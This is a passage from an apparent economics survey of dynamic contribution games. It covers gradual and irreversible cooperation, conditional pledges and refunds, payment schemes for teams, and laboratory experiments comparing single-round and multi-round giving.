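Suppose ten shopkeepers are deciding whether to open in a new district, where a shop covers its costs only if more than 42 per cent of the ten shops are open. Once four are open, a fifth shopkeeper gains by opening whatever the others do, and so does everyone after that. With three open, a shopkeeper who opens knows that the rest will soon follow. If that takes only a day, the early losses are small and opening is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the first shop, so in every equilibrium all ten open almost at once if they can react quickly enough.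 The first shopkeeper's move influences the others because it is permanent. If shops could close again at no cost, the others would have less reason to rely on it.

Slow reactions or large numbers of players can undo this. Gale constructs an equilibrium in which all ten shopkeepers wait until the fifth period. If one opens early, the others still wait until then, so the early shop pays its costs sooner without getting anyone else to open sooner. With a hundred shopkeepers, the wait lasts until the 43rd period, which is about six weeks if a period is a day but more than three and a half years if it is a month. With enough players, there is even an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests, because the first investor would have to wait too long for others to join.

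Gale doubts that short periods are always realistic for investment decisions across a whole economy, because people need time to build things and to see what others have built. His optimistic result therefore applies best to small groups whose members can quickly see and respond to each other's moves.

### Which final contributions are possible

In the 2001 article, Gale asked where a monotone game can end if players do not discount the future and so care only about the final outcome. According to Matthews's summary, the game can end at an outcome only if some path leads there along which no player could ever do better on its own than by waiting for the end.

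Suppose the two towns take turns paying for the tram line without its rail connection, and each is to pay 50 million in the end and gain 10 million. Town A can first pay at most 16.7 million, because a larger payment would already give B more than 10 million, and B would then pay nothing. B can then pay 27.8 million. Next, A can raise its total to 35.2 million and B can raise its total to 40.1 million, and the payments continue in this way towards 50 million each.

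With three or more players, some divisions of the cost are impossible even though every player would gain from them. Matthews (2008), in *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, illustrates this with three players who each value total contributions of X at 2√X. One player acting alone would contribute 1 for a net gain of 1. Two acting together would contribute 4 for a combined net gain of 4, and all three would contribute 9 for a combined net gain of 9.

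Suppose a plan has A and B pay 4.5 each while C pays nothing. A and B would each gain 1.5, which is more than either could gain alone, but they would gain 2 each if they each paid 2 and stopped. The plan fails even if they never agree to do this. On any path to 4.5 each, one of them, say B, is the last to go above 2. At that point, B can instead bring its total to exactly 2 and stop. A has already paid at least 2 and cannot take it back, so B gains at least 2, compared with the 1.5 it would get by following the plan.

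In general, no group of players can be made to pay so much that every member would have been better off if each had paid less and everyone outside the group had paid nothing. Matthews uses the term "undercore" for the set of outcomes that meet this condition and in which no player would gain by immediately paying more. In the example, the towns can come close to the efficient total of 9 only if each pays between 1 and 5. C therefore cannot free ride, even if A and B would rather fund the full project themselves than each build alone.

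Matthews (2006), in *Smooth Monotone Contribution Games*, contrasts games in which contributions cannot be undone with repeated games, in which players can withdraw cooperation in any period. The folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can usually sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. Irreversibility, by contrast, limits how unequally players can share the burden and how fast they can cooperate.

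The test is also close to sufficient in some games. Matthews shows that players can reach almost any outcome in the undercore if periods are short enough, the project's benefits rise smoothly at a decreasing rate, and paying more never benefits a player immediately. These conditions matter because in the all-or-nothing project with unequal stakes, partners who discounted the future even slightly could reach only one division of the cost.

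### When a concession strengthens the other side

A step can also be too large because it raises the other side's payoff if cooperation breaks down, as in Compte and Jehiel's 2004 model of payments into a fund. Matthews describes that model as the most general treatment of strategic gradualism. Lockwood and Thomas cite a 1995 paper by Compte and Jehiel that applies a related idea to negotiations, where one side's concessions raise the other's payoff if the dispute has to be settled formally.

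In a simple example, two towns, A and B, are dividing a grant of 10 million. A demands all of it, and B offers A nothing. Either can call in an arbitrator, who splits the difference between their current positions and charges each town 0.5 million. Neither town can withdraw a concession. Both expect to settle on 5 million each if they keep talking.

If A immediately lowers its demand to 5, B will call the arbitrator, who would split the difference between 5 and nothing. A would get 2.5 and B would get 7.5, or 7 after the fee. A can therefore lower its demand only to 9 at first, which leaves B with exactly 5 from arbitration. B can then offer 2, A can come down to 7, B can offer 4, and A can come down to 5, which B can accept. Neither town would gain by calling the arbitrator at any point in this sequence.

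The size of the steps depends on how much a breakdown costs. If arbitration cost each town 2.5 million, A could lower its demand to 5 in one step. If arbitration were free, A could not safely concede anything. Cheap and fair arbitration may therefore make voluntary concessions harder if the arbitrator takes earlier concessions as the starting point.

### When players can take cooperation back

If irreversibility forces the countries to disarm slowly, they might do better with steps they can reverse. Suppose they put missiles into storage instead of destroying them, and can return them to service at no cost. Each could then store 100 missiles in the first period. A country that took its missiles back would get 100 points for one period and nothing afterwards, because its rival would take its own back too. With a discount factor of 0.8, that is worth the same as 20 points in every period. Keeping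 to the agreement is worth 50 points in every period, compared with 40 for the irreversible path.

Lockwood and Thomas find the same tendency when players can lower their cooperation by up to a fixed percentage each period. Cheating becomes more profitable because a player can now cut back as well as stand still, but punishment also becomes harsher. The harsher punishment outweighs the extra gain from cheating when the percentage is small, and in the linear case it does so at any percentage. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate fully at once. At a given level of patience, however, slight reversibility does not remove the need for gradual steps.

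These calculations assume that a country loses only one period's payoff when its rival cheats. If a country could return missiles to service and win a war before its rival reacted, the protection gained by destroying missiles would be worth much more. Storing them works only if each country can see the other taking missiles out of storage and respond in time.

Cooperation can also be gradual for other reasons. Governments can always reverse a tariff cut, yet they have cut tariffs slowly. In one explanation that Lockwood and Thomas mention, early cuts move workers out of protected industries, and some of those workers lose the skills they used there. This makes returning to protection less attractive, so governments can trust each other enough to make further cuts.

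Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey reach a less favourable conclusion about reversibility in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*. They study players who build up a lasting public good and whose behaviour depends only on its current stock. If players can withdraw their investments, the stock can settle at any of a range of inefficient levels, however patient they are. If they cannot withdraw them, the highest level at which the stock can settle gets close to the efficient one as players become more patient.

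The rule from Dockner and Nishimura's model helps to explain why. Suppose two towns share an emergency fund that does not lose value over time. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and one more unit in the fund brings each town a yearly benefit of 0.15 − 0.001X, where X is the size of the fund. If a town expects the other to withdraw 0.05 a year for each extra unit, it stops adding when the fund reaches 50. If withdrawals are impossible and the other town already pays nothing, the other town cannot respond to a larger fund by paying less, so the first town keeps adding until the fund reaches 100. Some free riding remains, because the efficient size is 125. At an interest rate of 1 per cent the gap is smaller, since the first town stops at 140 and the efficient size is 145.

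The argument is weaker for a public good that wears out. The towns have to keep paying to maintain a park, so if one pays more, the other can still pay less, even if it can never take anything out. Battaglini and colleagues find that the possible long-run levels of the good converge to a single level only as wear and tear approaches zero.

The two conclusions about reversibility differ mainly because players use withdrawal differently. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, players remember who defaulted and cut back only as a punishment, so in equilibrium they never need to. Battaglini and colleagues, who later tested the comparison in the laboratory, model players who cannot single out a defaulter and may draw on the stock just because it is large, which gives each player less reason to add to it. What a player can take back also matters. Lockwood and Thomas let players reduce only their own cooperation,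 as when a country that had postponed building a weapon builds it, whereas anyone allowed to withdraw from a common fund can take money that others put in.

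## When does a conditional pledge do better than paying in steps?

Instead of paying in instalments, partners can pledge money that they will owe only if the pledges cover the whole cost. Economists call this a subscription game. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) give the example of homeowners who pledge money for a swimming pool. If the pledges are large enough, the homeowners' association collects the money and builds the pool. Otherwise, nobody pays. Admati and Perry compared the subscription game with their game in which payments are sunk, and found that partners who take turns pledging reach an efficient outcome.

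### Why promises succeed where payments fail

In the example of a project that costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two partners, A and B, with δ at 0.9 and costs proportional to payments, the partners may never start if they take turns paying. If they take turns promising instead, A promises 49.5 in the first period and B promises the other 50.5 in the second. Both promises then fall due, and A gains 10.5 and B gains 9.5.

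B could hold out by promising only 49.5 and leaving A to add the last 1. B would then gain 10.5 a period later, but that is worth only 9.5 today, so B is no better off for holding out. Nor can the partners get stuck with neither promising anything. If A promised slightly more than 58, B could gain more than 18 by promising the rest. Waiting could never be better for B, because the whole surplus is 20 and would be worth only 18 after a period's delay. A can therefore always secure a gain of nearly 2, which is better than promising nothing and gaining nothing.

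Paying and pledging differ in how much a partner still stands to gain after its first move. If A has already paid 49.5, it still stands to gain the full 60 and would pay up to 6 more to avoid a period's delay, so B has a reason to leave some of the cost to A. If A has only promised 49.5, it stands to gain 10.5 and would add only about 1 to avoid the delay.

Conditional pledges also work for projects that have some value before they are finished. In a single round of sunk payments for the tram line, a town that paid nothing would still benefit from the track built with the other town's money. Under a conditional pledge, that money would be refunded and no track would be built. The refund in effect raises the completion jump from 4 million to the full 64 million, so both towns can pledge 50 million and build the line at once.

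The collector must return the money even if the total falls only a little short. Suppose A pledges 50 million and B pledges 35 million. If the collector built an 85-million line, A would gain 1 million and B 16 million, so both would prefer it to a refund. If B expects the collector to build that line instead of returning the money, it will pledge 35 million, because it would gain only 14 million from the full line.

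### A collector who refunds

When partners pledge at the same time, a refund does not by itself rule out failure. If each expects the other to pledge nothing, neither will pledge 100 for a benefit of 60. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, argue that careful players would nevertheless avoid this outcome. Their collector buys the good if contributions cover its cost and otherwise returns them. With the same figures, the argument runs as follows:

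1. Neither partner will pledge 60 or more, because it can't gain by paying that much.
2. Each partner can work this out about the other, so it knows that a pledge of 40 or less will never complete the project.
3. A pledge slightly above 40 might complete it, and costs nothing if it doesn't, so both partners pledge more than 40.
4. Each then faces a gap of less than 60 and would rather fill it than let the project fail.

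The third step depends on the refund. Without it, a partner that gave 41 to a failed project would lose the 41, so giving nothing would be safer.

A good that comes in several sizes is harder to fund. Suppose two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. The first costs 1 and the second costs 1.3, so both are worth buying. If the collector holds one round and buys as many lights as the money covers, the neighbours won't buy both. At least one would have to give 1.15 or more, and that neighbour could give 1 less and lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7.

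Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting the money in stages. If the first round doesn't cover one light, the collector returns everything and stops. If it does, the collector sets aside enough for as many lights as the money covers, returns any excess in proportion to what each person gave, and holds another round for the next light. The process stops when a round fails to pay for another light. The neighbours can now give 0.5 each in the first round and 0.65 each in the second. Someone who gives less in the second round saves at most 0.65 and loses a light worth 0.7.

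As in the tram timetable, a shortfall ends the process, but here the collector ends it. The neighbours, like the towns, would want another chance after a failed round, so the collector has to refuse them one.

The staged version needs a stronger assumption about how players reason. One neighbour might pay for the whole first light if it expected to pay less for the second, so both could wait, each hoping the other will do this. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out only by requiring each player's strategy to remain best whatever small mistakes the others might make. Their result holds for any minimum stage size, however small. If the good can vary continuously, giving slightly less makes it only slightly smaller, and the free-rider problem returns.

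Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. They argue that a little uncertainty would hardly affect the result for a single light. But in Battaglini and Palfrey's model of large groups with private costs, if success requires even 1 per cent of the population to join, each person's expected gain falls to zero as the population grows. Even a mediator who asked everyone about their costs and advised them whether to join couldn't prevent this. The group can succeed at once only if the number of people needed grows more slowly than the population raised to the power of two thirds.

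### Deadlines, bonuses and single chances

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refundable pledges with groups of ten people who had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars. Each person privately knew what the project was worth to them. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, but with refunds alone the groups funded only 43.5 per cent of them. Campaigns that started slowly tended to fail, apparently because people stopped cooperating when they saw little cooperation from others.

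In another version, contributors to a failed campaign also received a bonus of 20 per cent of what they had pledged in the first minute. Groups funded 67 per cent of the projects in this version. The bonus makes it irrational for everyone to pledge nothing, because anyone who expects failure can earn money by pledging. It must not be too generous, though. In the example with A and B, a 20 per cent bonus on a pledge of 50 would pay 10 after a near miss, as much as the partner would gain from success. In theory nobody collects the bonuses, but a third of the campaigns in the experiment still failed, so somebody has to finance the bonuses. Cason and colleagues calculate that the extra successes could cover the cost.

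Another way to prevent failure is to let each person pledge only once. *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game* (Tajika 2019) studies pledges that fall due on completion or at a fixed deadline. Suppose A and B have two periods. If A pledges slightly more than 40 in the first, A can't pledge again, so B knows that only B can finish the project. B pays the rest because it is less than 60. Neither partner will plan to wait until the second period, because either could do better by pledging slightly less in the first. Tajika proves that the contributors complete the project immediately in every equilibrium if there are at least as many periods as contributors and contributors lose part of their pledges when the project fails.

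The penalty for failure matters because, with a full refund, both partners could use their only chance to pledge just 10 each, and the project would fail. Neither would lose anything, and neither could gain by filling the gap of 90 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman's argument, by contrast, depends on a full refund to make generous pledges safe.

The rule is hard to keep because few fundraisers want to turn away a second gift. Tajika suggests that a specialised agency could protect its reputation by refusing such gifts. The rule would also be wrong for a good of variable size, because early contributors could give little and rely on later ones.

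Repeated pledges can be useful when backers are unsure whether a campaign will succeed. Deb, Oery and Williams, in *Aiming for the Goal*, model a campaign in which one donor cares about the project itself and other backers want a product in return. By contributing over time, the donor sends a costly signal of how much the project is worth to them, which encourages the others to join. The donor and the other backers prefer different equilibria, but all benefit on average from this signalling.

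### Paying people to work at the right speed

Partners who contribute effort over several years may be unable to pledge it, because nobody can tell how hard each of them is working. Cvitanić and Georgiadis (2016), in *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games*, design a payment scheme for a team that can observe only the project's progress. Without the scheme, the members work too little, and they do too much of their work early to encourage the others.

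Consider again the two-person team with a reward of 60 each, a discount rate of 0.1 a year and 30 units of work to do. The scheme has four parts:

1. Both members must accept it before work starts.
2. During the project, each pays a fee into an account that earns interest. The fee rises with progress, from 3.9 a year at the start to 7.9 at the end. If either misses a payment, the team dissolves and both get nothing.
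3. On completion, each receives 100.7. The money comes from the project's total reward of 120 and the 81.4 in the account.
4. If the project finishes late, the members still receive no more than 100.7 each, and the surplus in the account has to be destroyed.

Each fee equals the other member's cost of working at the efficient pace, plus a fixed charge of 1.9 a year. Each member therefore bears the whole team's costs through its fee and its own effort. Finishing brings a member 100.7 and ends a charge that would be worth 19.3 if it continued forever, so completion is worth the project's full value of 120 to it. Each member then chooses the pace best for the team. Faster progress also raises the fees sooner, which cancels the advantage of working too hard early on. The team therefore works at the efficient pace and finishes in 5.7 years instead of 10.4.

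The members must commit to destroying any surplus, even though both would rather keep it. If they could share it, they would gain by working slowly while the account grew. They also need enough cash for the fees, which in this example is about 23 each at the start, more than the 19.3 each stands to gain from the project. Cvitanić and Georgiadis show that if progress is predictable, a scheme that also depends on the date can avoid this problem by charging fees only when the project is off schedule. If progress is partly random, the scheme can balance its budget only on average.

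Cvitanić and Georgiadis prove that efficient work is an equilibrium under their scheme, but not that it is the only one. Yuan (2026) proposes a scheme for a team employed by a principal. Each member publicly chooses the message "collaborate" or "monopolize", and the messages determine everyone's bonus if the project succeeds. Full effort is the only outcome left after members repeatedly rule out inferior strategies.

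### What a pledge needs

Partners who pay in steps need to see the total and be able to stop. A conditional pledge also requires someone to collect the money and a completion condition that the collector can check. A bank balance is easy to check, but partners may disagree about whether a piece of work is finished. Georgiadis and colleagues studied a manager who keeps extending a project. Such a manager could indefinitely postpone a pledge that falls due on completion. Bowen and colleagues found that unequal partners can also come to disagree about when to stop, so they should agree on the condition before they start.

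Partners also must not be able to withdraw or reduce their pledges. Suppose a project needs 100, A and B have each pledged 50, and the collection closes at midnight. If they can reduce their pledges, B could cut its own to 41 a minute before midnight, and A would have to add 9 or lose the project. A could try the same thing, and if both made their cuts too late for either to make up the shortfall, the project would fail.

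If nobody can enforce the pledges when they fall due, the partners are again playing a one-round game. For an all-or-nothing project, keeping the pledges can still be an equilibrium, and making them helps because each partner can use them to predict what the others will do. Pledges do not help with the tram line, because a town that breaks its pledge while the other pays gets 30 million instead of 14 million.

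The promise becomes more useful if breaking it carries a penalty, such as a fine or a loss of reputation. If the penalty is k, the most a town will pay in the last round rises from b/(1 − λ) to (b + k)/(1 − λ). A single payment of 50 million would require k to be at least 16 million, but a smaller penalty can still make the steps larger. If k is 4 million, fully patient towns can pay 30 million and then 20 million, completing the line in two rounds instead of four.

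Breaking a promise may also carry a psychological penalty. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2020) study pairs who make non-binding promises about their effort on a joint project. They find that evolution tends to favour people for whom this penalty is intermediate, and that such people reach second-best outcomes.

Partners can also make their promises binding a little at a time. Avoyan and Ramos apply this idea in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* to a game in which players often fail to coordinate on high effort. In theory, the efficient outcome is the only possible one when players gradually commit to what they announce. In the laboratory, this procedure raised payoffs more than non-binding communication did.

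Samejima combines a pledge with sunk payments by making only the final payment binding. In the project that costs 100, A promises to pay the last 40 once B has paid 60. B pays, and A keeps the whole surplus of 20, which is worth 18 in the first period because B pays in the second. Without the promise, B might leave A another 6 to pay. Once A has made it, A gains only 20 from completion and would add at most 2 to avoid a period's delay, so B can't count on A to cover a larger shortfall. If both partners can make such promises, both gain, though the one who moves second gains more.

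Conditional pledges are faster and safer than paying in steps if the partners have a reliable collector. The table compares the options for the tram line. It assumes that the towns are fully patient, that they make any pledges simultaneously, and that they follow the timetable of 14, 16, 12 and 8 million if they pay in steps. Losses are relative to never starting.

| | One-off unconditional pledge | Enforceable conditional pledge | Small sunk steps |
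|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement needed | Someone to make each town pay what it pledged | Someone to collect or refund the money and check the completion condition | None, if both towns can see the total after each round |
| Loss to a town that pays or pledges its share while the other defects | 20 million | None | At most 5.6 million |
| Number of equilibria | One, in which neither town pledges | Many, including failure and every split in which neither town pays more than 64 million | Many, including different timetables and one in which neither town pays |
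| Time to completion | Never | One round | Four rounds |

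## Do people in experiments give more when they can give in stages?

The two towns could finish their tram line in steps, but paying nothing is always an equilibrium too, and the theory doesn't settle which they would choose. Economists have therefore run experiments, mostly with students playing for small sums. In two clear comparisons of single-round and multi-round games, people gave about twice as much when they could give in stages. They did so even in games where, according to the models, a self-interested player has no reason to give anything.

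### One round against four

Duffy and colleagues ran the chip game described earlier, in which three players with 6 chips each need to put 12 into a group account. Some groups had one round and others had four. Completion gave each player a jump of 10 cents in half of these sessions and no jump in the other half. Each of the four versions had 60 participants from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, who played 15 games and changed partners after every game. The table gives the average number of chips a group contributed.

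| Version | All 15 games | First five games | Last five games | Groups that reached 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, jump | 3.02 | 4.44 | 1.83 | 0 of 300 |
| Four rounds, jump | 6.51 | 8.43 | 4.97 | 38 of 300 |
| One round, no jump | 2.65 | 4.23 | 1.29 | 1 of 300 |
| Four rounds, no jump | 5.16 | 7.24 | 3.25 | 18 of 300 |

Giving roughly doubled in the four-round version, both with and without the jump. The result with the jump seems to support Marx and Matthews. Only the four-round version has an equilibrium in which players complete the project, and only four-round groups completed it, though seven out of eight of them failed. Without the jump, however, players who care only about their own money should contribute nothing in any round. Four rounds added 3.5 chips with the jump and 2.5 without it, and Duffy and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

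The jump did double the number of completed projects among four-round groups, a gap that would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the jump made no difference. But it had little effect in the last round, where it should matter most. When a group had between 6 and 11 chips in the account after three rounds, players added an average of 0.38 chips each with the jump and 0.30 without it. Another 49 groups with the jump ended on 10 or 11 chips. In each, a single player could have finished the project at no loss if they had known what the others were about to do.

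These tests can easily miss a real difference, because each compares only four sessions with four others. If every session of one kind is paired with every session of the other, a result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only if at most one of the 16 pairs shows the opposite difference. The doubling of contributions was large enough to pass. The finding that the jump didn't enlarge the effect of extra rounds is much less secure.

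Other experiments also suggest that giving people repeated chances to contribute helps. Duffy and colleagues describe one by Andreoni and Samuelson, in which pairs cooperated more and earned more when the stakes of a single prisoners' dilemma were spread over two plays, especially if the first play had the smaller stakes. In another, by Choi, Gale and Kariv, groups gave more towards a threshold good, which requires a minimum total contribution, when they had several rounds. Having people move one after another helps less reliably. Of five earlier studies that Duffy and colleagues cite, three found no increase in giving and two found more cooperation.

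### Giving without seeing

Schelling's argument for small steps depends on each party seeing what the other has done. To test it, Duffy and colleagues recruited another 60 participants for a version with four rounds and no jump, in which players learned the group's total only after the last round. Groups contributed an average of 4.15 chips, clearly more than the 2.65 in the one-round version and not clearly less than the 5.16 in the four-round version with visible totals. About 60 per cent of the increase from one round to four therefore occurred without players learning anything between rounds, so that part can't be explained by players responding to each other's contributions.

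Without the jump, players who could see the total contributed in 34 per cent of cases if the others had given something in the previous round, and in 9 per cent if the others had given nothing. When the totals were hidden, the figures were 21 and 17 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So players who could see the total did reciprocate, but this raised the average total only a little.

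Duffy and colleagues suspect that mistakes account for much of the rest. A player who intends to give nothing can only err by giving too much, and has four chances to do so in four rounds. In each round, around 10 to 15 per cent of players gave something even though the others had just given nothing. If each of them gave one chip, three extra rounds would add about one chip to a group's total. The actual increase was 1.5 chips when totals were hidden. Where players could see the total, some of these gifts may have been attempts to get cooperation started.

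Haita-Falah (2021), in *Bygones in a public project*, tested a different explanation, that people give more in stages because they can sink money early. Players with equal stakes contributed to a threshold good in two stages and saw the results of each. In one version, but not the other, their first contributions were already sunk when they chose their second. Players gave more in the second stage if their first contributions were sunk, and the difference was larger when they had given more in the first stage. Haita-Falah concludes that sunk contributions explain at least part of the advantage of giving in stages.

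People might behave like this because they hate to abandon something they have paid for, or because they have worked out what they stand to gain. Suppose a player has put 40 into an all-or-nothing project worth 60 to them. If the 40 is nonrefundable, they should be willing to pay up to 60 more to finish. If they would get it back when the project fails, they should pay at most 20 more. The gap between the two amounts equals the first payment, so it grows with that payment, as it did in the experiment.

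That calculation doesn't explain the chip game with hidden totals. That game had no jump, so each chip cost its owner a net 5 cents no matter how many they had already given. Sunk money could have raised contributions there only if people felt committed by their earlier payments. Haita-Falah's experiment also had two stages in both versions, so it can't show how much of the gap between one round and several comes from sinking money early.

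### A jump that people responded to

Baker and Halloran (2018), in *Dynamic Contributions to a Public Project*, found a stronger response to the completion jump. Groups of five, with 20 tokens per member, had ten rounds to reach a completion point of 60 tokens. Members earned 10 cents for each token they kept. Under a flat schedule, each contributed token paid every member 6 cents. Under a rising schedule, each of the first 20 tokens paid every member 4 cents, each of the next 20 paid 6 and each of the last 20 paid 8. Baker and Halloran tested both schedules with and without a 30-cent bonus per member on completion. Their 130 undergraduates, at two universities in Pennsylvania, each played one version four times in changing groups, producing 104 group results.

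The bonus replaced the usual return on the sixtieth token, so the jump was worth 24 cents under the flat schedule and 22 under the rising one. Near completion, each token a member contributed lost them a net 4 cents under the flat schedule and 2 under the rising one. The critical contribution was therefore 6 tokens under the flat schedule and 11 under the rising one. Five members would together contribute at most 30 or 55 tokens in a single round, fewer than the 60 needed, but they could complete the project in equilibrium over ten rounds.

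With the bonus, 34 per cent of groups completed the project under the flat schedule and almost half did under the rising one. Without the bonus, about a fifth of groups across the two schedules combined completed it. Baker and Halloran estimate that, compared with a flat schedule and no bonus, the bonus raised the chance of completion by 31 percentage points under the flat schedule and by 47 under the rising one. Without the bonus, the rising schedule made no clear difference.

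The evidence that the jump matters is weaker in some other comparisons. Groups with a rising schedule and no bonus did not clearly contribute less in total or complete fewer projects than groups with a flat schedule and a bonus. All the estimates also come from only ten sessions.

The best evidence for the theory is how groups behaved when only a few tokens were missing. Once the remaining gap was no larger than the critical contribution, any member could close it alone without losing money. Of the groups with a bonus, 25 got that far before the final round, and 23 of them finished. In the chip game, players responded much less in the last round, perhaps because they had only four rounds and many groups got close to 12 too late to see how little was missing. Baker and Halloran suggest that longer games, larger groups and fewer repetitions may all have helped their participants complete more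 projects.

Most groups failed because they never came close to completing the project. In three of the four versions, no group completed it without contributing at least 20 tokens in the first three rounds. In the fourth, which had the rising schedule and the bonus, only two groups completed it after a slower start. The stepwise timetables in the theory can start with very small payments, but real players may take a small start as a sign that the others aren't serious. Baker and Halloran's figures can't establish this, because a generous group would both start quickly and finish. The experiment also can't show whether having ten rounds helped, because it had no one-round version for comparison.

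### When players can take money out

Players in the chip and token games could never take back their contributions, but Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) let some groups do so in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*. Their public good lasted from one period to the next and paid every member each period, with each added unit raising the payment by less than the one before. In groups of three, each member received 20 units per period to keep or invest, and in groups of five, each received 16. After each period, a die roll gave the game a three in four chance of continuing. The 129 participants played ten games each.

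In half the versions, members could also withdraw up to an equal share of the stock. The table compares the median stock after about ten periods with the Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which players respond only to the current stock, and with the best path for the group.

| Version | Group size | Median stock | Markov-perfect equilibrium | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals allowed | 3 | 16 | 7 | 576 |
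| Withdrawals allowed | 5 | 26 | 6 | 800 |
| No withdrawals | 3 | 306 | 44 | 576 |
| No withdrawals | 5 | 350 | 42 | 800 |

Groups that could not withdraw built up more than ten times as large a stock as groups that could. In theory, being able to withdraw hurts players who respond only to the stock but helps those who can coordinate on the best available threats, with which a group of three could sustain a stock of 520. The groups did not cooperate in this way, and withdrawals made up 28 per cent of decisions in groups of three and 36 per cent in groups of five.

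The participants here could take out units that others had put in, which makes withdrawal more tempting and investing riskier. The results therefore don't refute Lockwood and Thomas's more favourable view of reversible steps.

Groups that could not make withdrawals also did far better than the Markov-perfect equilibrium, partly because their high early investments stayed in the stock. In every version, the median participant invested between 10 and 15 units in the first period, compared with less than 4 in equilibrium. When withdrawals were possible, people later took much of this out. Participants who could not make withdrawals also kept investing after the stock had passed 64, the level it approaches in equilibrium, and they built up larger stocks in later games than in earlier ones. In the chip game, by contrast, contributions fell with experience.

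Threats and rewards may account for some of this extra investment. In all versions, people invested more when their group had invested more in the previous period. Battaglini and colleagues classify 79 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators (people who give more when others do) in the version that doesn't allow withdrawals, but only 27 per cent in the version that does. They don't have a good explanation for the difference.

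The experimenters also ran one-period games in which participants received the payoff that the rest of the longer game would bring in the Markov-perfect equilibrium with withdrawals. Nobody could be rewarded or punished later, yet at most starting stocks people invested about as much as in the full game. So in the version with withdrawals, people seem to have behaved mostly as if only the current stock mattered.

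*Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), reports a less favourable effect of irreversibility, which reduced early contributions in a repeated public goods game and prolonged any initial gap between two players' contributions. Players who could monitor each other only imperfectly cooperated less and gave less throughout. Monitoring therefore mattered more in this experiment than in the chip game.

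### More decisions or a ratchet

People may also start cautiously when a large first contribution commits them to keep giving at least as much. Gallier and Sturm (2021), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, required each contribution to be at least as high as the previous one, or strictly higher. Participants gave less at first than they would have without this rule, because a high contribution would have raised the minimum for later periods and exposed them to free riders. Their contributions then increased, but not enough to make up for the low start.

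Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, compared such a ratchet with more frequent decisions. They were motivated by the Paris Agreement, which requires countries to submit a more ambitious climate pledge every five years. The 368 student participants played five rounds in 92 fixed groups of four. In each round every member received 100 units, worth about 1.67 euros, and each unit contributed paid every member half a unit. There was no completion point and no jump, so a purely selfish player should give nothing.

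Some groups made one decision per round. Others made five and could add to their contributions each time. In half the groups of each kind, a member's contribution had to be at least as large as in the previous round. The table shows the average contribution per member in each round.

| | One decision per round | Five decisions per round |
|---|---|---|
| No ratchet | 31.5 | 59.5 |
| Ratchet | 28.7 | 58.4 |

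The ratchet made no clear difference to average contributions. When members made one decision per round, it cut first-round contributions from 46.4 to 20.9 but raised fifth-round contributions from 11.1 to 35.6, and the two effects roughly cancelled out over the whole game. More frequent decisions roughly doubled contributions with or without the ratchet, and also slowed the usual decline. Without the ratchet, contributions fell from 67.8 in the first round to 52.1 in the fifth when members decided more often, compared with a fall from 46.4 to 11.1 when they decided once per round.

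Participants with five decisions per round began cautiously, giving an average of 17.7 units in the first, and then added to this. Gallier and colleagues attribute the result to reciprocity. When members made one decision per round without a ratchet, those who had given more than the others cut their next contribution by an average of 17.2 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. Large gaps between members therefore lower contributions, and small steps keep the gaps small. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) had already proposed that small commitments help by protecting people from giving much more than their partners.

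Gaps between members' contributions would shrink somewhat just because each decision involved less money. Without the ratchet, the average contribution per decision fell by a little over 60 per cent, from 31.5 to 11.9 units. But the spread between members' contributions and those of their partners, measured across the middle half of cases, fell by more than 80 per cent, from 35 units to 5.8. Members therefore matched each other more closely even after allowing for the smaller sums.

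The experiment had no version in which members decided five times without seeing what the others gave, so it can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of having more chances to give. Those extra chances were important in the chip game. Mistakes seem a less likely explanation here, because a stray unit or two matters little when each member has 100 to give. Duffy and colleagues had suggested that visible totals might matter more if players had 60 tokens instead of 6.

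### Small stakes and student players

The incentives in these games are often tiny. If all three players in the chip game have put in one chip per round, a player who puts in the fourth chip as planned gains 5 cents with the jump and loses 5 cents without it. The theory therefore predicts success with the jump and zero contributions without it, but someone who likes to be generous, or is tired of calculating, could easily ignore 5 cents. Participants earned an average of $15.25 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes, including $5 for turning up.

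Some players also misunderstood the game. In Baker and Halloran's experiment, 33 groups completed the project, and in 16 of them someone kept contributing in later rounds, when extra tokens benefited nobody. Most of these groups wasted only a couple of tokens, but one wasted 30. Nearly all of this waste happened the first time people played.

Higher stakes would probably make careless payments rarer, so giving in stages might lose whatever advantage comes from having more chances to make mistakes. They would also make being the only one to pay more painful, which should make small steps more valuable. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be larger. But mistakes probably don't explain the whole advantage, because in the last five of the 15 chip games, when participants knew the rules well, four-round groups still gave more than twice as much as one-round groups, with or without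 the jump.

Students may also differ from the officials or managers who would decide on a large project. Duffy and colleagues note that there is little evidence that people in experiments reason backward by more than one or two rounds. A town's advisers could work through the whole timetable, so they might respond more strongly to a completion jump than the students did. But if there were no jump, they would also see that nobody has a reason to make the last payment, and they might stop contributing earlier than the students, who kept giving anyway.

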